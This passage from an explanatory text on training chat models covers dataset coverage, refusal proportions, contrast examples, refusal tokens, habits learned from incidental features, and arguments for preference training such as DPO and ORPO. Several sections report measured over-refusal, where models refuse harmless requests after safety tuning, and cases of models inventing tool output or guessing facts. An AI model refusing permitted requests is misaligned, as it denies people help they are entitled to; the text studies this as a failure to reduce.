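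Because admissions of ignorance and safety refusals share machinery, training one can disturb the other. Son and colleagues fine-tuned models on both in sequence. When they taught admissions of ignorance first, the models learned both and kept their general abilities. In the reverse order, the models still refused unsafe requests at a high rate but lost much of their general capability and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

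## What the dataset must cover

Some failures that look like limits of SFT come from gaps in the training data. LIMA often lost track of conversations until its data included 30 dialogues. LLaMA 7B was more likely to follow dangerous instructions when its safety examples were all phrased as questions. Before concluding that a model needs preference training, a developer should check whether better demonstrations would solve the problem.

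What instruction tuning teaches a chat model depends largely on the dataset's *coverage*, which has two parts. *Range* is the variety of instructions, constraints, response lengths and languages in the dataset. *Balance* is how much of each it contains, especially of similar requests that need different responses, such as those the model should refuse and those it should answer. Coverage is separate from the dataset's size and the quality of its individual examples. For example, a dataset of ten thousand flawless recipes would be large and high-quality but have hardly any range.

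### The number of different instructions

To tell range apart from size, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, did this with an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one string with another. The rule "iss → art", for example, turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because it applies only to the first match. They trained very small models on a million examples each time and divided the million among different numbers of rules. If $I$ is the number of rules and $S$ the number of examples per rule, then

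$$I \times S = 10^6$$

so 200 rules would get 5,000 examples each, and 1,000 rules would get 1,000 each. The test used rules that the model had never trained on. With fewer than about 300 training rules, the models failed the test no matter how many examples they had of each. With more than 1,000 they did well, even when each rule had few examples.

Models trained on 10,000 or more rules still handled new rules even when a few rules took up most of the million training examples. Models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse once the distribution was uneven enough, because the rarest rules hardly appeared and the models were in effect training on too few rules.

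The rules also had to be of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules made of repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc", and tested them on less repetitive ones. Models trained on 500 or fewer of these rules never generalised, and mixing several types of pattern helped only when the dataset had enough different rules. An earlier paper with the same kind of task, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), reached similar conclusions but acknowledged that a synthetic setup may leave out factors that matter in real instruction tuning, such as knowledge from pretraining.

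Because of that limitation, neither 300 nor 1,000 can be used as a target for a chat model. The small models had to learn what an instruction is from the training rules alone. A pretrained model has learned much more before tuning, which is why the Llama 2 model that Hewitt and colleagues tuned only on poems could still answer ordinary questions in prose.

The general pattern did hold in a pretrained model, Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues gave it algebraic rules such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$ to apply inside longer expressions. Training on more rules made it better at applying unfamiliar ones, with the total number of examples fixed at 50,000. They also report that replacing part of an established dataset with more varied instructions improved code models and general chat models.

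Later evidence on real format constraints is more mixed. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on more types of IFEval constraint helped much less on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench than on IFEval itself. More variety is a sensible default, but it does not guarantee that a model will handle what the dataset left out.

### The longest response in the data

Response length is a clear example of how a dataset's range can limit a model. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight leading models for texts of up to 30,000 words, including a 10,000-word article on the Roman Empire. None could produce much more than 2,000 words, although they could read far longer inputs.

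The researchers suspected the SFT data. They took 180,000 chat examples, removed every response above a certain length, and trained the base model GLM-4-9B on what was left.

| Longest response allowed | Share of the data kept | Longest output after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

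The last two rows make it unlikely that dataset size explains the result. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 3,400 examples to a dataset of more than 170,000, yet the longest output doubled. A plausible reason is that SFT teaches the model when to produce the end marker, and every example in the capped data ended by the cap.

Bai and colleagues then needed long responses to train on, which existing models could not write in one go. They had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs in order. This produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Adding these to the ordinary SFT data removed the limit, letting models write more than 10,000 words at once. A round of DPO then improved the results further.

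A follow-up, *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), argues that a small amount of tuning is enough if the long examples are good, and repeats the figure that only 0.1% of responses in the chat data were above 2,000 words. The 2,000-word ceiling applies to models of 2024, but a similar limit can arise for any property that the training responses never have.

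### Constraints that general data leaves out

Manacá, the small Portuguese-language model from the previous section, may show the same effect for format constraints. Despite general SFT on 291,223 examples, it scored 0% on six types of constraint in the Portuguese version of IFEval:

- starting with a given phrase
- ending with a given phrase
- using a minimum number of capital letters
- writing an exact number of numbered items
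- writing an exact number of bullets
- writing an exact number of paragraphs

Three other small models also scored zero on all six. Tucano2-qwen, which builds on Qwen3, scored between 33% and 100%. Menezes and colleagues think the difference probably comes from synthetic examples written specifically for format instructions, which Qwen3 had and Manacá largely lacked.

The zeros are limited evidence. The overall scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of 36 prompts, and many constraint types seem to have had only two or three items. Zero successes in three tries is compatible with a true success rate above 50%. Manacá scored zero on capital letters because its tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so the model cannot write a capital. Tucano2-qwen also had far more pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the SFT data. Still, the zeros on five other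 constraint types, which all need counting or exact placement, fit the earlier finding that models learn constraints from examples that contain them.

The range a dataset must cover also includes chat templates, and Manacá learned only one. When Menezes and colleagues asked an intermediate version of the model four questions in three other templates, the average probability it gave to the tokens it generated fell from 0.656 to 0.347. In one of these templates, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo of a plant.

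### Contrast examples

If a dataset contains only dangerous requests paired with refusals, the model isn't shown where to stop refusing. It can then refuse requests it should have answered, which is called *over-refusal*. The dataset therefore also needs *contrast examples*, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse, paired with helpful answers. For example, a contrast example for a request to break into a house might be a question about getting into one's own house after losing the key.

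In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured how much such examples help. They trained the Llama 3 8B base model on general conversations and added data from CoCoNot, which has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples. The refusals cover unsafe requests and other kinds, such as requests with missing details. The table gives the share of each type of request that the model refused.

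| Training data | Unsafe requests | Incomplete requests | Answerable requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General conversations only | 55.2% | 37.7% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 99.2% | 92.4% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | 99.2% | 86.6% | 18.2% |

One contrast example for every ten refusals was enough to cut over-refusal by more than 40%, and the model still refused nearly every unsafe request. However, the contrast examples made it worse at noticing incomplete requests. The answerable requests in this test were deliberately close to the boundary, so a model that refuses 18% of them would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

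Refusals can also spread to unrelated topics. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took the Alpaca dataset, which contains almost no refusals, and added refusals to questions that were unclear about time or concerned events after the model's pretraining data ended. Adding only these refusals raised the refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions from about 0% to 15%, and as few as 200 had a visible effect. When the researchers paired each refusal with a question about a dated event that the model could know, the refusals no longer spread to trivia in this way.

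### The proportion of refusals

How many refusals a dataset should contain is harder to settle. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, investigated this in 130 training runs on five existing chat models that can handle Arabic. They tracked two rates:

$$B = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt}), \qquad H = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

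A good model has a low $B$ and a high $H$. The test set had 10,823 benign prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, all written by people.

Training on refusals alone made the models refuse almost everything, which would have looked like success to anyone who measured only $H$. $B$ passed 80% within 10 training steps (320 refusals, at 32 examples per step) for three of the models and within 30 steps (960 refusals) for the other two.

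Adding helpful answers made the models selective again. In the table, a 95/5 mixture is 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals. Each cell lists $B$ and then $H$, both in percent.

| Model | Before this training | 80/20 mixture | 95/5 mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
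| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

No single proportion suits all five models. At 95/5, four of them refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but Fanar refuses only 79%. Fanar had already been refusing many benign prompts, so the helpful answers trained it to refuse less while the refusals trained it to refuse more.

For each model, Zbib and colleagues then picked the run with the lowest $B$ among those where $H$ was at least 90%. These runs refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of benign ones. When they repeated the selected settings with other random seeds, $H$ stayed above 90% in every run for four models and in two of three runs for Fanar.

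These results are good on harmful prompts but not on benign ones. The selected mixture lowered $B$ for ALLaM and Fanar but roughly doubled it for the other three models. In the test, the selected Qwen2.5 7B refused about 2,010 benign prompts and about 1,160 harmful ones, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals were mistakes. Raising the target for $H$ from 90% to 95% would have added between 8 and 23 points to $B$, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

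The runs probably differed in more than the proportion. Zbib and colleagues did not keep the exact number of examples for each mixture or equalise the amount of training. Across ALLaM runs with an 80/20 mixture, $B$ ranged from 12.2% to 25.8%, far more than it varied between seeds in the selected settings. Another language model produced the refusal labels, which matched human judgments 88.7% of the time. A response that does not count as a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Of 44 such responses to harmful prompts that people checked, 25 were harmful, and the rest were partial refusals, confused answers or safe alternatives.

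Manacá's developers faced the same trade-off, but they started with a model that refused almost nothing. Early in the project, they increased the number of refusals in the dataset to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, and the model refused half of 34 harmless test prompts. With 1,700 general examples, it refused 8. Some of those 8 were requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis, and after the developers added more examples of such requests, the number of refusals fell to 4.

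They then varied the share of general data more systematically, from 10% to 60% of the total, while keeping the refusals fixed at 1,539 and the other helpful examples at 280. The second column below is calculated from those numbers.

| General data | Refusals as a share of the total | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
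| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues found that 40–50% general data worked best and note that over-refusal rises again at 60%. That rise is only two prompts out of 34, with one training run at each setting, and they accept that it could be noise. The drop from 11 mistaken refusals to 3 is much more convincing. But the scan changed the dataset's size as well as its balance, because it added general data to a fixed number of refusals. The dataset grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the model trained for more than twice as many steps at the top of the range as at the bottom.

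Refusals made up between a third and three-quarters of the data in Manacá's scan, while 5% was enough for most of the Arabic-capable models. Manacá hardly ever refused before its safety training, whereas the others already refused about 70% or more of harmful prompts. The right proportion depends on how often the model already refuses, so a developer has to find it by measuring both rates.

### The same request in another script

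The harmful requests in the Arabic training data were all translations into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Many people write Arabic online in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues tested whether the selected models also refused harmful requests written this way.

| Model | Harmful Arabizi prompts refused before | After selected SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 70.0% | 74.8% |
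| Fanar 9B | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 43.3% |

Refusals increased for every model, so some of the training transferred, but none reached the 90% that nearly all of them had reached in standard Arabic. Llama had the highest refusal rate partly because it refused so much in general, including 57.1% of benign Arabizi prompts.

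The obvious explanation for the gap is that the training data had no Arabizi, but nobody has yet trained the same models with Arabizi examples to check. The models may instead understand Arabizi less well. The Arabizi test is also rougher than the main one, because GPT-4o-mini converted the prompts, people found 8 of 30 sampled conversions unnatural or invalid, and the automatic judge was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi responses. The gap for the two Qwen models is so large that these problems alone are unlikely to explain it.

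### A control for the refusal rate

Since the right balance varies between models and uses, Jain and colleagues looked for a way to adjust it without retraining. During SFT, they put one of two special tokens at the start of every response, a *refuse* token if the response was a refusal and a *respond* token otherwise. The model learns to predict the token first and then to write a matching response. When someone uses the model, the software emits the refuse token whenever

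$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $T$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold means more refusals.

A developer can also use a separate token for each kind of refusal. With the threshold at 0.1 for two of the five kinds, the model refused 90% of the requests it should have refused in one group, up from 85%, and 94% in the other, up from 86%. Over-refusal rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single token for all refusals, the same threshold raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%.

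The token did not make up for missing contrast examples. Without them, adding the token changed over-refusal little, from 31.8% to 32.9%. With them, it reduced over-refusal from 18.2% to 13.3%, even with no special threshold. The response also didn't always match the token, as the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after a respond token. None of this involved preference pairs, and the researchers concluded from their first trials with DPO that the model had to learn these refusals in the SFT stage.

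### Habits from incidental features

Even a reasonable number of refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless requests if they are all worded alike. Kim and Kim found that a fixed refusal sentence increased over-refusal, and they also tried 15 different phrasings of it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of harmless requests that sounded harmful with the fixed sentence, 55% with the varied phrasings, and 71% with no refusal sentence.

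The explanation after the refusal also mattered. Some versions of the data gave only reasons, either generic ones ("this kind of behavior is illegal") or ones that named the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal"). The model answered 66% of the harmless requests after training on generic reasons and 80% after training on specific ones. It also complied with harmful requests slightly more often, 4–5% of the time compared with 2–3%. A generic reason would fit almost any request, so it doesn't tie the refusal to what the user wants to do.

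*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often share features unrelated to that behaviour, and the model can learn to use those features as a cue for it.

Their clearest example comes from Tulu 3, whose training data is public. That data includes CoCoNot, the dataset that Jain and colleagues used. About 250 of the CoCoNot examples correct a false claim about an invention. In one, a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he did not. After training, Tulu 3 also rejected true claims in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

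The SFT loss helps to explain why. Suppose the data has $n$ questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" with a false claim and $m$ with a true one. A model that paid attention only to the phrasing would fit the data best by rejecting the claim with probability

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{phrasing}) = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

If $n$ is 250 and $m$ is zero, this value is 1, and checking whether the claim is true does not lower the model's loss. If $m$ is also 250, the value is 0.5, and the model can lower its loss a good deal by using what it has learned about inventors.

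Murray and colleagues tested this by retraining with different numbers of each kind of example. The model rejected fewer true claims when they either removed the false claims from the training data or added true ones with proper answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as intended. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced mistaken rejections, so the mistaken rejections depended partly on examples with other phrasings.

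A model can learn to refuse in response to a cue as narrow as a product name. Tulu 3's data includes several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refused a range of harmless questions about that phone.

An automated search also found misplaced behaviour of this kind in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum was incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. These failures resemble those of Tulu 3, but the commercial models' training data is not public, so nobody outside the companies can trace the failures to particular examples.

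Murray and colleagues studied three such habits in Tulu 3 8B, including a tendency to give very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and found that later training generally did not remove them. They compared the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, measuring each habit as the difference in behaviour with and without the feature that triggers it. Some differences grew in the later stages and others shrank, with no clear pattern.

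Tulu 3 learned a habit from its SFT data that led to wrong answers and persisted through later training. In one of its mathematics datasets, many prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and 65% of the responses use a Python library for algebra. Tulu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to invent the library's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems, without changing their meaning, increased its use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit remained after RLVR, even though RLVR rewards correct answers in mathematics. A developer who finds a habit like this has good reason to correct the SFT data, because neither DPO nor RLVR can be relied on to remove it.

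## Arguments that imitation is not enough

Better demonstrations can fix many failures, including lost conversations, outputs that stop short and refusals of harmless requests. The case for a preference stage is that some failures would remain however good the demonstrations were. Four arguments support it:

- SFT gives the model no examples of what to avoid.
- SFT trains the model on text that others wrote, so the model never learns from its own errors.
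- SFT makes no use of the fact that judging a response is often easier than writing one.
- SFT can teach a model to assert things it does not know.

Each argument identifies a real gap in SFT, but preference comparisons may not be the only way to fill it.

### SFT has no bad examples

A demonstration shows a good response but not what makes it good. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory guides to language models, gives the example of two correct explanations of gradient descent, one within the user's two-sentence limit and one a page long. A demonstration can show the short answer, but a preference pair that contrasts it with the long one also shows that length is the problem.

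Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found that SFT can make bad responses more likely. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the chosen responses from a set of preference pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The model begins an explanation with probability $q$, and otherwise writes something else, such as another question. Once it has begun, it finishes well with probability $a$ and vaguely ("and stuff") with probability $1-a$. The chosen and rejected responses then have probabilities

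$$\pi(y_w \mid x) = q\,a, \qquad \pi(y_l \mid x) = q\,(1-a)$$

The SFT loss on the chosen response is $-\log q - \log a$. In the DPO loss, $q$ cancels because both responses contain the same opening. The loss depends only on how far training has moved $a$ from its starting value $a_0$:

$$h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}$$

The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.1 and treats the first row as the reference model.

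| State of the model | $q$ | $a$ | Chosen | Rejected | SFT loss | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| Usually begins an explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Usually finishes well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the chosen response has become ten times as probable, but the rejected one has become nearly seven times as probable, so the SFT loss has fallen a lot while the DPO loss has barely changed. In the third row, the DPO loss is as low as in the last row, although the model still begins an explanation only one time in ten. This is a good reason to run SFT before DPO.

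The toy model also shows that SFT can discourage some responses. Between the second and fourth rows, the SFT loss falls from 0.92 to 0.33, so further SFT on this prompt would also make the vague ending less likely. SFT raises the probability of the parts of a rejected response that match the chosen one and lowers it where the two differ. OPT-350M was new to dialogue, so at first it may have been learning mostly what the two responses shared.

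Hong and colleagues added a penalty to the SFT loss instead of a separate preference stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 48.4% of the time after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, since the same recipe applied to Llama 2 produced outputs that could not be evaluated. Still, a developer can use preference pairs without adding a separate training stage for them.

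### The same responses with and without a contrast

A fairer test of whether bad examples matter is to train one model on the chosen responses alone and another on the full pairs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* while developing an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The table gives the average over ten tests and three of the individual scores.

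| Training | Average | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model before this experiment | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses raised the average by 2.6 points, although three scores fell, including IFEval, which dropped slightly more than it did with the additional SFT.

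The harm from imitation is surprising because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these tests, well above the model that was imitating it. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen's responses were weaker than the data the model had already trained on, which included more than two million examples. Besides using bad examples, DPO differs from SFT because its loss compares the model with a frozen reference. The experiment did not test a version of SFT with a similar tie to the starting model, so some of DPO's advantage may come from that tie rather than from the bad examples.

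The choice of pairs came from earlier work on what its authors call delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by training on pairs in which *both* responses are worse than its own, provided that one is better than the other. (Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3, so the two results are not fully independent.)

Their simplest experiment counted section headings in bold. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them per response.

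| Training data | Headings per response afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the examples. DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the better and worse responses, far past anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on a contrast can therefore teach a model more than the better response contains, but the contrast doesn't limit how far the model moves in that direction.

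The same thing happened less dramatically with general quality. Geng and colleagues took Tulu 3 8B after SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests, and trained it with DPO to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average rose to 63.4. Training on Tulu 3's own preference data, which was made with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. Even pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B raised the average to 59.3, although the better of the two averaged only 45.8.

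They also prove that this can work in a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the ideal weights, so that 1 is perfect. Suppose the student has $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the better teacher $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and the worse teacher $\alpha_r = 0.1$. Imitating either teacher could drag the student down, but the difference between the two teachers points toward the ideal weights. The central condition for improvement is

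$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. With these numbers the first term is 0.072, so $e$ must stay below 0.09. When a model has very many weights, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $e$ is close to zero. Language models that learned from similar text may share errors, however, and the proof covers only the classifier.

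Tulu 3 got worse when it was trained on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 72B and the smaller 32B or 14B version. In both cases, the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching Tulu 3 to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

### How much the chosen response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters a great deal, not only its contrast with the rejected one. Starting from the same Tulu 3 SFT model, they used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then built pairs from different grades. The SFT model scored 12.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen response was the best of the five, DPO raised the score to between 33.6 and 36.5, whichever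 grade they rejected. When the rejected response was the worst of the five, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved.

Widening the gap while keeping exactly the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

In one special case, Pan and colleagues show that DPO is almost the same as SFT. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model itself. When $\beta$ is small, DPO's gradient is approximately

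$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero because the weight updates from a model's own random samples cancel out. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses, plus a weak tie to the reference model. The results were also close in practice. SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.5% on GSM8K, while this form of DPO scored 37.6 and 79.7%.

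SFT on the chosen responses helped here, although it hurt Olmo 3. The most likely reason is that the Tulu model could still gain a lot from imitation, at least on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model had also selected the responses, so this "SFT alone" used information from comparisons.

The disagreement over contrast is partly about measurement. Most of the effect that Pan and colleagues found was on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, their model scored 79.3% with low-grade chosen responses and 80.4% with the best. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests and also found that widening the quality gap within a pair made no further difference past about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Many of Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have been past that point.

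Deliberately adding bad examples can help. When Ettinger and colleagues updated an older preference dataset with stronger models, the average on their chat tests did not improve (55.4, versus 55.5 with the old data). Including responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. High-quality chosen responses help most until a model has little left to learn from imitation, when contrast with worse responses seems most useful.

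### The model never practises on its own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that someone else wrote. When someone uses the model, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covers. The natural remedy is to train it on responses it generates.

This argument does not support every kind of preference training. In the Olmo 3 and delta-learning experiments, other models wrote the responses in the preference pairs, so DPO gave the model no more practice on its own text than SFT did.

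In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran a carefully controlled comparison of fixed and on-policy pairs. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using human preference data. One version was trained with DPO on the fixed pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. GPT-4o preferred the on-policy version's summaries. A second pass over the fixed pairs did not close the gap, but an on-policy round after DPO on the fixed pairs improved the model further without new human judgments.

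A smaller amount of on-policy data also helped in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. When the model itself generated the rejected responses in 10% of the training data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

It is less clear that these models improved by learning to recover from errors. Swamy and colleagues doubt this explanation because a language model normally cannot delete a bad token. A reasoning model can write a correction and continue, though, so the explanation may fit reasoning models better than models that write short summaries.

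SFT can use on-policy data as well, if a developer applies rejection sampling to the model's own responses and keeps only those that pass a check. Without the check, random samples would have no effect on average, for the same reason that the second term dropped out of the DPO gradient above. With a check, let $f(y)$ be 1 for a response that passes and 0 otherwise. The average gradient over the responses that the developer keeps is

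$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\, f(y)=1\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\theta}\big(f(y)=1 \mid x\big)$$

The first step of SFT on outputs filtered by a check raises the probability of passing that check, which is also the aim of reinforcement learning with the check as the reward. The two methods diverge later because the model changes and the saved outputs no longer represent what it would generate. A developer can fix this by generating and filtering new outputs with the updated model.

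Results from Geng and colleagues fit the view that the filter is essential. They ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 50,000 of its own unfiltered responses, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7. They used the model's most probable responses, not random samples, so the formula does not predict exactly zero change. When they paired the same responses with worse ones from a 3-billion-parameter model and ran DPO, the average rose slightly, to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2.

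Filtering discards failed responses, so it provides no training examples for prompts where the model always fails. One way to address this is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the student's own text. When a program can't check the responses, filtering usually relies on a reward model, which is itself trained on comparisons.

### Judging can be easier than writing

For human annotators, the fact that judging is easier than writing mainly makes data cheaper to collect, as Rafailov and colleagues pointed out. A deeper version of the argument is that a model needs fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to write. If so, it makes sense to train a judge first and then use it to train the writer.

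It is hard to explain why training a separate reward model first should help. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, it gains nothing. Any language model $\pi$ defines a reward function, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose the separate reward model can represent exactly these functions, and every training step finds its best solution. Then fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and optimising the language model against it gives the same result as fitting the language model to the pairs directly. The reward model also adds no information, since its scores for new responses all derive from the original pairs.

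Yet the on-policy summarisers did better, and Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the on-policy stage barely helped, so the amount of data was probably not the reason. The variety of the human data was probably not the reason either, because the advantage persisted when all the pairs came from a single model.

The explanation they favour is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that a good judge is a simpler thing to learn than a good writer. They give the example of a maze. To judge a route, one has to check that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall. To produce a route, one has to know which way to turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple judges first, the writer only has to be one that some simple judge would rate best:

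$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}) \subset \Pi$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of language models that training could produce, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ is the set of simple reward models, and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ is the set of language models that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO on fixed pairs has to search all of $\Pi$, whereas the two-step method searches only the smaller set $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$.

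Two findings on summarization support this. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than language models used as their own judges, even when both started from the same model and were trained on the same data. And a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries was nearly as good at picking the best of several as a reward model of the same size as the writing model. The evidence comes from one task and one family of older models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis.

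The premise fails when judging takes as much knowledge as writing. Anyone can write "1895" as the year a football club was founded, but only someone who knows the year can tell whether it is right. The premise also fails when the standard for a good response is so complex that a model cannot learn it from fewer examples. A judge can also be simple because it has learned the wrong thing. Raschka notes that reviewers may favour longer answers because they look thorough, and a reward model can learn to do the same.

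Even where the premise holds, the experiment does not compare preference training with SFT, because both versions of the summariser learned from preference pairs. The judge could also be learned without preference pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach that Swamy and colleagues draw on, infers a reward function from *demonstrations* and then optimises it.

### Imitation can teach confident guessing

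Manacá, the small Portuguese-language model, gave two different invented dates for the founding of the football club Flamengo. Better demonstrations might not fix this problem. Suppose a developer adds the correct answer, 1895, to the SFT data. The SFT loss has the same form whether or not the model learned that date in pretraining, but the effect differs. If it did, the example trains it to answer with what it learned. If it didn't, the example also trains it to produce a specific date when it has no basis for one.

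John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. He added that, conversely, training a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know teaches it to withhold answers. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, developed the argument in an essay the same month, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He considered it the strongest reason to use reinforcement learning when users ask factual questions. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can penalize wrong guesses.

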